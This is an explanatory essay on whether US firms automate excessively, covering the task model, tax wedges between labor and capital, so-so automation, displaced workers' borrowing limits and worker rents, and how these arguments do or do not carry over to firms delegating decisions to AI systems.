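# Do firms automate too much, and does the economics apply to handing decisions to AI?

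## What excessive automation means, and how delegating decisions differs

Automation means having a machine perform a task that a worker performs or could perform. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo note in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that many economists consider a firm's decision to automate good for society even when it hurts some workers, and would help those workers through redistribution and training. But in models built by these three economists and several others, profit-seeking firms replace workers beyond the point that is best for society, and in a few of the models, beyond the point that is best for the firms.

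Firms also delegate decisions to AI systems, which means letting a system choose an action, with or without a person able to overrule it. If firms replace workers too readily, that may be evidence that they will also delegate decisions too readily. Whether it is depends on what firms compare when they automate, and on whether they face the same comparison when they delegate.

### The task model

The task model treats production as a set of tasks and assigns each one to workers or machines by cost. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the field, introduces the model with the example of making a car, which involves designing it, procuring parts, assembling them and welding them. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the approach to a 1961 model by the economist David Champernowne. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) developed it into a theory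 of growth in which firms adopt labor-saving inventions only in countries with high productivity, because workers are still cheaper where wages are low.

In Nakamura and Zeira's simple version of the model, a worker produces one unit of any task for a wage w. A machine needs k(j) units of capital to produce one unit of task j, and each unit of capital costs R, which covers interest and depreciation. Tasks run from the easiest to mechanize to the hardest, so k(j) rises with j. A firm uses a machine wherever R × k(j) is no greater than w. Because the machine's cost rises with j and the wage does not, machines do every task up to a single cutoff and workers do the rest. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) also let worker productivity vary across tasks, and they order tasks by the ratio of worker productivity to machine productivity. If cost alone sets the limit, the cutoff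 is the task where that ratio equals the ratio of the wage to the cost of capital. In their main case, the cutoff comes earlier, at the last task machines are technically able to do, where a machine is still strictly cheaper than a worker.

Suppose that an hour of a worker's time costs a firm $30, and that machines can do the same hour's work for $10 in the easiest task and $50 in the hardest. The firm automates every task up to the one where the machine costs $30. This is also the best outcome for society if the machine uses up resources worth what the firm pays for it and the worker's time is worth $30 in its next best use. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo prove a version of this for an economy in which the government must raise revenue. Once the government has set the best taxes on capital and labor, a planner who could directly choose which tasks to automate would choose the same ones firms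 do.

Automation can be excessive only if what the firm saves differs from what society saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo name two possible causes, subsidies to capital and a wage above what labor is worth to society in its next best use. Suppose $6 of the $30 the firm pays for labor is tax, and the worker's time is worth the remaining $24. A machine that does the job for $27 saves the firm $3, but society loses $3 because it spends $27 of resources to free labor worth $24. Automating any task that a machine can do for between $24 and $30 likewise saves the firm money at a loss to society.

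The machine at the cutoff costs $30 and saves the firm nothing, so moving the cutoff back slightly costs the firm almost nothing, while society recovers the full $6 on that machine. Economists call machines near the cutoff so-so automation because they displace workers while saving little. If taxes on machines are too high, or if a wage understates what labor is worth, firms automate too little.

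This argument holds only if cost, rather than the state of technology, stops firms from automating further. Nakamura and Zeira assume the opposite, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in their main case. In these models, wages are high enough that firms adopt every machine as soon as it is invented, so the last machine adopted may save a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a footnote that their case for restraining automation can fail under those conditions. Whether cost or technology is the limit depends on the industry and the year, and can't be determined from the algebra.

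### Externalities and corrective taxes

Taxes are one reason why a firm's costs differ from society's. Another is externalities, which Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes as indirect effects of consumption, production and investment decisions on people outside the transaction. These effects can be costs or benefits. For example, a factory owner pays for fuel and labor but not for the damage when the factory's smoke dirties a neighbor's washing. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, argues that employers likewise don't account for the social disruption caused by layoffs, which biases them toward too much automation.

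A pecuniary externality affects people only through prices or incomes. When well-paid newcomers move into a town and rents go up, existing tenants lose, but their landlords gain the same amount. Automation also has effects of this kind. Welders who lose their jobs to robots look for other work and push down wages there, which hurts the people already doing that work and benefits their employers. Economists treat such effects in a well-functioning market as transfers, which may be unfair but don't show that the total benefit is smaller than it could be.

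That reasoning fails when markets are incomplete, as Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) argue in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a stated event occurs, as insurance does. A worker can seldom buy insurance against losing her job to a machine, so the dollar she loses may hurt her far more than it helps whoever gains it. Greenwald and Stiglitz go further in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, finding that when people have imperfect information, there is almost always some tax that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This result is so general that it gives reason to doubt the market's level of automation is right without indicating whether that level is too high or too low.

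The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that a decision imposes on others. The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed it for polluters in 1920, as Helbling recounts, along with matching subsidies for activities that benefit others. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* gives the example of a paper mill whose waste costs a water company money. A tax equal to the damage gives the mill a reason to cut its waste wherever that costs less than the tax. In the wage example above, a tax of $6 on each hour of machine work would bring the firm's cutoff back to $24. Some economists object that the parties can strike a deal without the state. For example, a landowner can pay a polluter to emit less. Such deals are easier between two neighbors than between a firm and everyone its layoffs affect.

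### Excessive by what measure

The wedge is the gap between how much firms automate and how much automation would be best by some benchmark. Automation can be called excessive only relative to such a benchmark. Suppose a machine saves its owner $5,000 a year and costs the worker it displaces $3,000 a year in lower pay. Total income rises by $2,000, so the firm was right to buy the machine if the benchmark is total output. Someone who values a dollar to the worker as much as two dollars to the owner would count a $1,000 loss and call the same purchase excessive. A third benchmark is joint profits, which are highest at the level of automation that all the firms in a market would choose if they could sign a binding agreement. This benchmark matters when one firm's layoffs reduce another firm's sales.

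Even within one model, whether automation is excessive can depend on the benchmark. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when taxes favor capital over labor strongly enough, a small cut in automation raises welfare. The cut is certain to raise net output only if the supply of labor also responds more strongly to after-tax pay than the supply of capital does to after-tax returns. Their welfare measure gives workers no special weight, because the model has one representative household that both works and owns the capital. The welfare gain comes from higher employment, not redistribution, so a reader who also cares about distribution would need to consider it separately.

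### Execution, choice and the power to overrule

In the task model, a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within a task. A weld made by a machine is equivalent to one made by a worker, so the only difference is cost. Restrepo allows for exceptions, such as customers who prefer to deal with a person, but the basic model does not include a machine that does the task differently because it has different information or pursues a different goal.

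*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) describes delegation theory as the study of transferring authority when the parties have unequal information and conflicting objectives. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points to recent work that treats delegation to AI as more than dividing up tasks, because responsibility and accountability move along with authority.

A firm can hand over execution, the choice of action, or the power to stop or overrule. A bank hands over execution when software assembles a loan applicant's file, the choice of action when software approves or refuses the loan, and the power to stop or overrule when no loan officer can reverse the decision or switch the system off. The bank can hand over any of these without handing over the later ones. Automation and delegation overlap when the task itself consists of choosing, as when software takes over the dispatching of sales orders from a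 clerk. Each can also occur without the other. A welding robot that follows an engineer's program automates work without choosing anything, and a system that resets prices every minute may make decisions that no employee ever made.

Managers can keep the formal power to overrule an AI system but lose it in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that drafts the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off. For example, a loan officer who picks among three offers written by the system has no chance to choose one that it left out. This argument is theoretical, with no measurement of how often this happens, but it suggests that counting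 human signatures is a poor way to find out how much a firm has delegated.

The power to overrule also differs from the other two because an organization that loses it may be unable to correct later mistakes. *Behavioural feasible set* observes that theories of delegation generally assume the organization can revise the limits it has set. A bank that finds its software refusing good applicants can take back the decision only if somebody still has the power to do so. The basic task model doesn't include this problem, because its cutoff moves back whenever wages or machine prices change, and firms rehire at no cost.

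### Too much for society, or too much for the firm

Over-delegation in the social sense means that a firm delegates more decisions to AI than is best for society, typically because others bear part of the harm from bad decisions. For example, a lender may profit from a cheap automated system whose wrongful refusals mostly harm applicants. Over-delegation in the private sense means that a firm delegates more than is best for itself. Either can occur without the other. An organization can also delegate too little in either sense, by keeping decisions with people when an AI system would serve it, or the public, better.

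The distinction matters because a firm that delegates too much for its own good loses money and has a motive to notice, but it has much less of a motive if the losses fall on outsiders. In the basic task model, automation can be excessive only for society, because firms minimize their own costs by assumption and so never automate to their own detriment.

Private over-delegation therefore needs a different explanation, and one candidate is conflict inside the firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much of a job to delegate to an AI system and whose employer cares about the quality of the result. In one version, relying on the AI causes the worker a personal loss equal to δ times the square of the share delegated. The worker delegates nothing if the personal gain from delegating is zero or less, part of the job if the gain is between zero and 2δ,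 and all of it if the gain is larger. This rule doesn't depend on the employer's interest in quality. Workers who do little checking may delegate the whole job and pass on whatever the AI produces, leaving the firm with more delegation than it would have chosen.

Firms also have reasons to hold back from delegating decisions to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 result that giving an AI system the formal right to decide weakens employees' incentive to find things out. A firm that values what its employees discover may therefore leave the decision to them even when the AI predicts better. Such a firm isn't delegating too little by its own benchmark, though it would appear to be if judged only on predictive accuracy.

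### What a model can be evidence of

Acemoglu and colleagues first derive an inequality involving tax rates, the responsiveness of labor and capital supply, and imperfections in the labor market, and prove that automation is excessive when the inequality holds. They then estimate those quantities for the United States to see whether it holds there. The equations alone are not evidence that any real economy automates too much, because they yield no excess when taxes are at their best levels. The evidence therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

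A finding of excessive automation therefore applies to delegation only if the same cause is present. A tax code that makes machines artificially cheap relative to employees could also make an AI system that approves loans artificially cheap relative to a loan officer. In that case, the automation result would be some evidence about delegation. It would not show whether the bank bears the cost of the system's bad decisions, or whether anyone at the bank can still reverse them. Answering those questions requires data other than tax rates and wages.

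## The US tax code and machines that barely outperform workers

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that in the 2010s, US taxes took about a quarter of what employers spent on labor but only about a tenth of the return on equipment and software. Such a gap can lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine that uses resources worth more than the worker's time.

Suppose a worker costs a firm 100, of which 25 is tax, and the worker's time is worth the remaining 75. A machine that does the same job uses resources worth 90 and carries 5 in tax, so it costs the firm 95. The firm saves 5 by buying the machine, but society loses 15 because it uses resources worth 90 to free labor worth 75. The loss falls on the public budget, which collects 5 in tax on the machine instead of 25 on the worker.

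This loss depends on what the worker does next. Her time is worth 75 if the alternative to this job is not working. If she moves to another job where she produces 100 and pays the same tax, society has spent 90 to free labor worth 100, so the machine was a good purchase. The argument therefore holds only if automation reduces total employment, rather than just moving workers between jobs.

### How heavily the US taxes labor and machines

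The effective tax rate on labor is the share of an employer's total spending on a worker that does not reach the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues count the 15.3 percent payroll tax, which employer and employee split, and personal income tax, which averages close to 10 percent for people below the top twentieth of earners. They also count as lost 35 cents of each dollar spent on benefits, because earlier studies suggest that workers value that dollar at about 65 cents. This gives a rate of about 25.5 percent, which has changed little over the decades. Including the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

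The effective tax rate on capital is the share of the return a machine must earn, after wear and tear, that goes to taxes of all kinds. If a machine has to earn 5 percent for investors to keep 4.5 percent, the rate is 10 percent. The three economists calculate this separately for equipment, software and buildings, for different legal forms of business, and for purchases financed with shares or with debt. They average the results, weighting each by how much firms invest in that way.

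The effective tax rate on a machine depends heavily on how quickly a firm can deduct the price from its taxable income. Under the ordinary rules, a firm that buys a machine with a ten-year tax life deducts 10 percent of the price in the first year, 18 percent in the second, 14.4 percent in the third, and so on. Under full expensing, it deducts the whole price at once. Suppose a firm with a 21 percent tax rate buys a $100 machine that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. The immediate deduction saves the firm $21 in tax, so it puts up only $79. A year later it pays 21 percent of the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10 percent more than $79 and the same return it would have earned with no corporate tax. The only remaining taxes are those that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. If the firm borrows the money, it can deduct the interest too, and the effective rate can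 fall below zero.

The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s, and then to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Faster write-offs explain about half of the decline up to the 2010s. In 2002 Congress began letting firms deduct an extra 30 percent of a purchase in the first year, a provision called bonus depreciation, and later raised the share to 50 percent and at times to 100 percent.

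### How far the gap moves the cutoff

Taxing capital at a lower rate than labor can make sense. A government that needs revenue does the least damage when it sets the lowest rates on whatever shrinks most when taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when people keep 1 percent more of each dollar after tax, they supply 0.7 percent more labor and 0.65 percent more capital. These responses, called elasticities, are close enough that they would justify similar tax rates.

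Employment would be too low even without taxes, however, because bargaining and other frictions hold wages above what workers' time is worth elsewhere. The three economists measure this second gap by how much pay people permanently lose after losing a job. Most studies put the loss between 5 and 25 percent, and they use 15 percent. Their test for whether taxes are biased against labor is then

(t_L + 0.15) / (1/e_L − t_L) > t_K / (1/e_K − t_K)

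where e_L and e_K are the elasticities of labor and capital, and t is the tax rate divided by one minus the tax rate. Each side is the harm from raising one more dollar through that tax, beyond the dollar itself. With the rates of the 2010s, the harm comes to about 45 cents for the tax on labor and 8 cents for the tax on capital. Shifting some of the burden from labor to capital would therefore raise the same revenue at a lower cost. The two sides become equal when the rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital, which are the optimal taxes in this model.

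Moving to those rates would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. Employment would rise by 4.02 percent, and the share of national income going to labor would rise by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of a 0.38 percent rise in consumption, partly because people who take jobs give up time they also value.

These figures are sensitive to the inputs. In the draft that Acemoglu and colleagues presented in March 2020, the optimal tax on labor was 9 percent and the gain in employment was 6.5 percent. Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, written for MIT's business school, describes their later policy brief, in which more balanced taxes raise employment by 5.85 percent and labor's share by 0.53 points.

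The tax cuts since 2000 account for less than half of the excess automation in the published estimates. In the model, the optimum is for machines to do 26.5 percent of tasks. They did 27.1 percent at the tax rates of 2000, when the rate on capital was 20 percent, and 27.6 percent at the rates of the 2010s.

The same tax cuts also raised employment in the model by about 1 percent, because cheaper machines made the remaining workers more productive. But they cost the government about $163,000 per extra job. A labor tax cut that lost the same revenue would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at about $46,000 per job. The case against the capital tax cuts is therefore that labor tax cuts would have created more jobs for the same money.

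### So-so automation and a tax to limit it

Automation displaces workers from a task, but it also lowers costs, which lets firms sell more and hire for other tasks. A machine that cuts the cost of a job from 100 to 40 frees 60 to be spent elsewhere. The machine in the opening example displaces just as much labor but saves the firm only 5, so it adds little demand for labor elsewhere to make up for the loss. So-so automation therefore does the most harm for each dollar it saves.

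Acemoglu and colleagues consider an automation tax aimed at such machines, which is an extra tax on capital in tasks beyond a chosen cutoff, where people still hold most of their advantage over machines. The rate that works best with the taxes of the 2010s is 10.15 percent. At that rate, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. The firm in the example saves 5 percent, so it would keep the worker. The table compares this tax with the other reforms in the paper, and its last three columns show changes from the tax system of the 2010s.

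| Reform | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Employment | Labor's share of income | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal taxes | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.18% |

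The automation tax on its own lowers net output by only 0.10 percent, because the machines it discourages save little. It is useful only when the government can't set the optimal taxes on labor and capital, for instance because capital would move abroad. With those taxes in place, firms automate the right tasks, and an automation tax would stop them from buying worthwhile machines.

When labor taxes can't fall but the government in the model can adjust the general tax on capital alongside an automation tax, it lowers the capital tax from 10 to 8.39 percent. A higher capital tax would also apply to machines in tasks that machines do far better than people, and those machines raise the productivity of workers in other tasks.

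The three economists say the government may need to steer research toward other technologies even after it corrects the taxes, if past tax breaks have already pushed inventors too far toward automation. Economists have also proposed taxing automation because displaced workers are slow to find new jobs or because layoffs reduce other firms' sales, and neither reason depends on a biased tax code.

Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick, two economists whose comments appeared with the paper, doubted that anyone could run such a tax. Katz pointed out that tax authorities can tell software from buildings but can't tell which tasks a program takes over, and that two programs in the same category can have opposite effects on workers. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases. Bonus depreciation, a simpler policy, had already created an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of new buildings as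 short-lived equipment. In the discussion, Acemoglu agreed that the tax's practicality needed rethinking and suggested cutting payroll taxes and the tax breaks for capital instead.

### Disputes over the size of the gap

Writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Garrett Watson argues against the paper in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. He argues that investment ultimately raises workers' wages, so taxing capital hurts them. In the Tax Foundation's model, making bonus depreciation permanent and letting firms deduct research costs immediately would raise output by 1.1 percent and create 230,000 full-time jobs. This conflicts with the paper less than it appears to, since capital tax cuts create jobs in both models. The paper's argument rests on comparing those cuts with a payroll tax cut of the same cost, which Watson does not do.

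Watson also denies that expensing is a subsidy, because firms deduct wages in full when they pay them and expensing treats machines the same way. Adam Michel (2026) makes the same argument in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They are right about the corporate tax, which doesn't affect the choice between a worker and a machine when the firm can deduct both costs immediately. But equal deductions don't make the total tax equal, because a worker's pay is also subject to payroll and income taxes, while the only taxes on a machine the firm can expense are those the firm's investors pay.

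Both critics cite figures in which the overall tax burdens on labor and capital are much closer. Watson cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that labor taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. Michel cites average tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. These averages include tax on large profits from past investments. A firm deciding whether to buy one more machine cares about the marginal rate, which is the tax on a new investment that only just pays for itself. Watson notes that full expensing reduces this rate to zero, which he considers desirable because such an investment leaves the investor no better off.

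Michel also objects that the low rate on capital is an artifact of timing, because expensing lowers taxes now and raises them later. Zwick had made the narrower point that the paper derives the corporate tax rate from each year's tax revenue, which falls temporarily when firms take large deductions early. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) avoids this problem by discounting all future taxes and deductions to their present value. It still finds low rates under current law, of 3.3 percent for corporate equipment and 1.8 percent for packaged software. Timing therefore doesn't account for the low rate on a new machine today, though these figures don't confirm the paper's estimate for the 2010s.

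Michel considers the employer's half of the payroll tax the only significant asymmetry left in a firm's choice between people and machines, and he argues that workers bear it through lower pay. If they bear all of it, abolishing the tax would raise take-home pay and leave the employer's cost at 100, so firms would automate exactly as much as before. This holds if people work the same amount whatever they take home. Displaced workers would then move to other jobs, and society wouldn't lose in that version of the opening example. The paper cites within-country estimates of the elasticity of labor supply from 0.46 to 0.76, which is high enough for the tax to reduce employment, though Katz suspected that the true figure could be lower.

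The elasticity of capital supply matters even more. Zwick was surprised that the paper treats capital as slightly less responsive than labor, and he cited a study of bonus depreciation that put the elasticity between 6 and 14. Robert Hall, another economist at the conference, thought any figure below one was extremely low, because wealthy people supply most capital and typical savers have little effect. Acemoglu replied that investment may respond strongly at individual firms while the nation's total saving does not, and that the best studies find an elasticity of about 0.7. With the other inputs unchanged, the test above stops showing a bias against labor once the elasticity of capital passes about 2.8, or about 5.9 if the tax rate on capital is 5 percent instead of 10. The paper's conclusion holds even if its estimate is far too low, but not if the elasticity is as high as the figures Zwick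 cited.

Zwick also objected that the paper assumes frictions in the labor market but none in the capital market, where small firms often struggle to borrow. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave capital the same 15 percent gap as labor, the gains from reform fell by about half. Katz added that American workers have lost bargaining power over recent decades. If so, wages have moved closer to what workers' time is worth, which would offset some of the bias from falling capital taxes.

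### Self-checkout and the evidence on so-so automation

Self-checkout is the standard example of so-so automation. Brown writes that it replaces labor without raising productivity. Watson objects that this ignores the useful work staff can do once they no longer run the tills. The strength of that objection depends on whether stores keep those employees or they find equally productive jobs elsewhere. Neither Brown nor Watson gives a figure for what a store saves, so the example only illustrates the theory. Stores also have little reason to count the time customers spend scanning their own groceries.

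Watson's counterexample is the cash machine. Each bank branch needed fewer tellers after the 1970s, but banks opened more branches, and the extra jobs offset the losses. If banks opened those branches because they had become cheaper to run, cash machines saved too much money to count as a so-so technology. Katz suggested that a technology might change category over time. Self-driving trucks might at first cost almost as much as the drivers they replace, so a tax might discourage firms from using them. But the trucks could later lead to investment in roads and depots that makes long-distance transport much cheaper and creates jobs in local delivery.

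Studies of automation as a whole are fairly favorable. Watson cites research on 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, though with some evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. Katz cites a study of France in which automation raised employment in industries that face foreign competition but not in others. For an exporter, a machine that saves 5 percent might make the difference between keeping a factory and losing it, which weakens the case for restraint in such industries. But none of these studies isolates the machines closest to the cutoff, and the last robot a firm buys can be barely worth its price even when the average one is very productive.

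Studies of the tax breaks themselves are more relevant. One found that US counties more exposed to bonus depreciation had 2 percent more employment and no change in wages. Another, which Zwick describes, found that firms buying more equipment because of the tax break hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Zwick thinks these studies suggest that the investment may help workers overall. That is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which capital tax cuts also raise employment. Olivier Blanchard, another participant in the discussion, was disappointed that the paper had no direct evidence that countries or industries with a larger tax gap automate more. Without that evidence, the estimated size of the effect comes from the model and the inputs chosen for it.

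Critics also dispute the economic trend behind the argument. The paper reports that labor's share of income in private nonfarm business fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Michel looks at national income after taxes and depreciation and finds labor's share close to its historical average of 69 percent. Zwick attributes much of the decline in manufacturing jobs to trade, for which he considers the evidence stronger. If the critics are right, taxes could still be distorting automation, but the fall in labor's share of income would be weaker evidence of that.

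### What changed in 2025

The tax breaks at issue in the paper had partly lapsed by 2025. The share of an equipment purchase that firms could deduct immediately fell from 100 percent in 2022 to 40 percent at the start of 2025, and it would have reached zero in 2027. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment and software. It applies to property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*.

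The law also required firms, from 2022, to spread deductions for domestic research over five years, including the cost of developing their own software. This penalized labor because firms could no longer deduct software engineers' salaries the way they deducted other wages, as the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer explains. Firms can now deduct domestic research at once but must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, according to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025).

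The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the marginal tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. The rate on research fell from −28.5 to −47.2 percent, a larger subsidy. Some of that research produces new automation technology, but much of the money pays engineers, so the subsidy's effect on the balance between people and machines is unclear.

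These seemingly large changes reduced the annual cost of using packaged software by only 1.7 percent for a corporation, and that of equipment by 2.5 percent. Software becomes obsolete within a few years, so most of its annual cost is replacement. The tax applies only to the return on top of that, whereas payroll tax applies to the whole wage. A 1.7 percent reduction changes a firm's decision only where software and a worker already cost almost the same.

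### AI by subscription

A firm that pays a monthly fee for an AI system has no asset to depreciate. It deducts the fee when it pays it, as it does with wages, so full expensing gives it no direct advantage. The AI vendor gets the advantage on the servers it owns and may pass some of it on through lower prices. But servers are only part of what the fee covers, and the buildings that house them do not appear to qualify, since full expensing applies only to buildings used to make physical goods.

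Payroll tax still applies only to the employee. A firm that pays an employee a $100,000 salary also owes $7,650 for the employer's half of the tax, for a total of $107,650. If an AI subscription could do the same work for $105,000, the firm would choose the subscription, though it would have kept the employee without the payroll tax. After deductions at a 21 percent tax rate, the employee costs $85,044 and the subscription costs $82,950, so the difference is smaller but the subscription is still cheaper.

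The newsletter article *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* also counts unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and administrative costs among the employer's costs. Some of these pay for real protection or work, so not all of them are distortions. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that the tax code also restricts deductions for investment in people's skills while letting firms expense machines. That difference would matter to a firm choosing between training its staff and buying software.

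Payroll tax can change a bank's choice between a loan officer and an AI system only where their costs are close. If the AI system costs $10,000 a year instead of $105,000, the bank would save money by using it under any plausible tax on wages. What the system can do, or what the bank allows it to do, would then limit its use. The system also would not be so-so automation unless its mistakes used up most of the saving.

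The Tax Foundation reports that economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed taxing robots, digital services and the generation of tokens, the small units of text that AI models produce. Michel objects that a tax on computing power would raise costs for every business that uses AI to make something else, and would push development abroad. The automation tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is much narrower. A flat tax on computing would also fall on tasks where AI is far cheaper than people and on uses that displace nobody. In their model, a government should leave these uses of capital alone or even subsidize them.

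## Displaced workers who cannot borrow, and jobs that pay above the market

Automation can be excessive even when the tax code treats workers and machines alike. In one model with this result, displaced workers take years to find new work and can't borrow in the meantime. In another, firms automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, so part of the firms' savings is money that the workers lose.

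### Why a missing loan makes automation too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model an economy with two kinds of occupation, only one of which firms can automate. Automation lowers wages in that occupation and raises them in the other, because the two complement each other. Workers in the automated occupation therefore want to switch, but they only occasionally get the chance. Those who switch may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are permanently less productive afterward because some of their skills don't transfer.

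A displaced worker's income therefore falls and later partly recovers. If she expects to earn more in three years, she would like to borrow now and repay then, but lenders often refuse, and nobody sells insurance against losing an occupation to automation. She has to cut her spending sharply in the early years, when an extra dollar is worth much more to her than later.

Automation costs money from the start, while its benefits build up slowly as workers move to jobs where they produce more. Firms discount those later benefits at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who aren't short of cash. These are mostly wealthy investors, since the richest tenth of US households own close to 90 percent of company shares. Displaced workers who have run out of money are much less patient, but firms have no reason to take that into account.

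Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, so a firm values a dollar next year at about 95 cents today. A displaced worker who is short of cash might value it at only 70 cents. If she could borrow $100 and repay $120 a year later, the repayment would be worth $84 to her today and about $114 to the lender. Both would gain, but no one will lend to her on those terms.

Slowing automation can partly replace the loan, because it keeps wages in the automated occupation higher in the early years. By itself this would hurt workers in the other occupation, who benefit from automation. The government in the model compensates those workers by discouraging some displaced workers from moving into the other occupation, which keeps its wages higher. Displaced workers end up with more income early and less later, which they prefer. Beraja and Zorzi prove that, in almost any economy of this kind, some combination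 of the two policies makes displaced workers better off and nobody else worse off.

Economists call such a market constrained inefficient, meaning a government could improve on it without supplying the missing loans or insurance. The fall in displaced workers' wages is a pecuniary externality, and it is inefficient here because these workers need the money sooner than the people who gain it.

The result requires both slow job changes and limited borrowing. If workers could switch occupations immediately, automation might still lower their pay, but the loss would be permanent and they would have no later rise in pay to borrow against. If workers could borrow freely, they would spread the loss over time themselves. The case for a tax also assumes that the government has no better tool. If it could send enough money to the right workers at the right time, it would do that instead of taxing automation.

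In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government should tax automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. They weight people's welfare so that the government would have no reason to redistribute income if everyone could borrow. The best tax is higher if the government also cares about inequality. In the long run the best tax is zero, because once workers have finished changing occupations, their incomes stop rising and they no longer need to borrow.

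### How much slower automation should be

Beraja and Zorzi estimate the best speed by fitting a more detailed version of the model to the US economy since 1980. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention, and in 22 years at the best speed. The tax on automation investment that achieves this slower speed starts at about 5 percent, peaks at 6.5 to 7 percent a decade later, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

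The tax raises overall welfare by the equivalent of a 0.20 percent increase in consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent. Later generations lose 0.08 percent because the tax reduces the value of firms and the dividends they pay. Unlike the policy in the simpler model, the tax makes some people worse off because the government no longer controls movement between occupations.

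In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the gain at about 4 percent, 20 times the published figure, and recommended at least halving the pace of automation. The published estimate depends on matching how quickly pay in automated and other occupations diverged after 1980. When Beraja and Zorzi assumed that pay diverged faster than it actually did, the gains were larger. In their other checks, which keep the actual wage history, the gains were between 0.19 and 0.29 percent.

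The gain from slowing AI could therefore be larger than 0.20 percent if AI displaces workers faster than earlier machines did. But Beraja and Zorzi expect AI that processes language to affect mainly skilled, well-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or factory workers. A loan officer with savings, for example, may not need to borrow at all.

The two economists also compare the tax with direct payments. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through payments would cost about $19,000 for the average worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. If the government collected from other workers only as much as the automation tax would have cost them, it would still be $923 billion short. The US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade had a budget of $551 million in 2022. In this model, at least, slowing automation looks much cheaper than compensating workers.

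Even so, the best policy may be a smaller subsidy rather than a tax. Governments often subsidize investment for other reasons, such as helping firms that struggle to borrow. Beraja and Zorzi interpret their result as a case for temporarily reducing those subsidies for automation.

### When the saving comes out of workers' pay

The second model concerns worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in her next best job. Rent can arise when a firm pays more than it has to so that employees work hard for fear of losing the job, when unions bargain for higher pay, or when licensing rules keep competitors out. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) argues that firms automate jobs with such rents too readily.

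Suppose a welder earns 100, her next best job is worth 80, and a machine can replace her for 95. If the firm buys the machine, it saves 5 and she loses 20, so together they are 15 worse off. The firm still gains because it no longer pays her the 20 above her next best job, which is more than the 15 wasted.

If the machine costs 70 instead, the firm saves 30 and the welder still loses 20, for a net gain of 10. Automating her job is therefore wasteful only when the machine costs between 80 and 100. In that range, society loses even if the welder starts her new job the next morning, whereas in the earlier example of biased taxes it lost only if the displaced worker stopped working.

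Rents also affect which jobs firms automate. If a machine could do either of two jobs for 95, a firm would automate the one that pays 100 and keep the worker in the one that pays 80. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that when new technology makes high-rent and low-rent jobs equally easy to automate, firms disproportionately automate the high-rent ones.

Eliminating jobs that pay above the market can make an economy less efficient. A firm that must pay 100 stops hiring once another worker would add less than 100 to its output, so the high wage leaves too few people in these jobs. When one of them moves to a job where she produces 80, output falls.

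This argument assumes that wages can't fall far enough to save the job. The welder would rather accept 94 than lose her job, and the firm would rather pay her 94 than buy the machine for 95. If they could make that deal, the waste would disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the extra pay as fixed, though they only need to assume that it doesn't adjust fully.

Some high pay is compensation for bad working conditions, not rent. If the extra 20 makes up for the fumes the welder breathes, she is no worse off in a cleaner job that pays 80. The machine then saves society the same 5 that it saves the firm.

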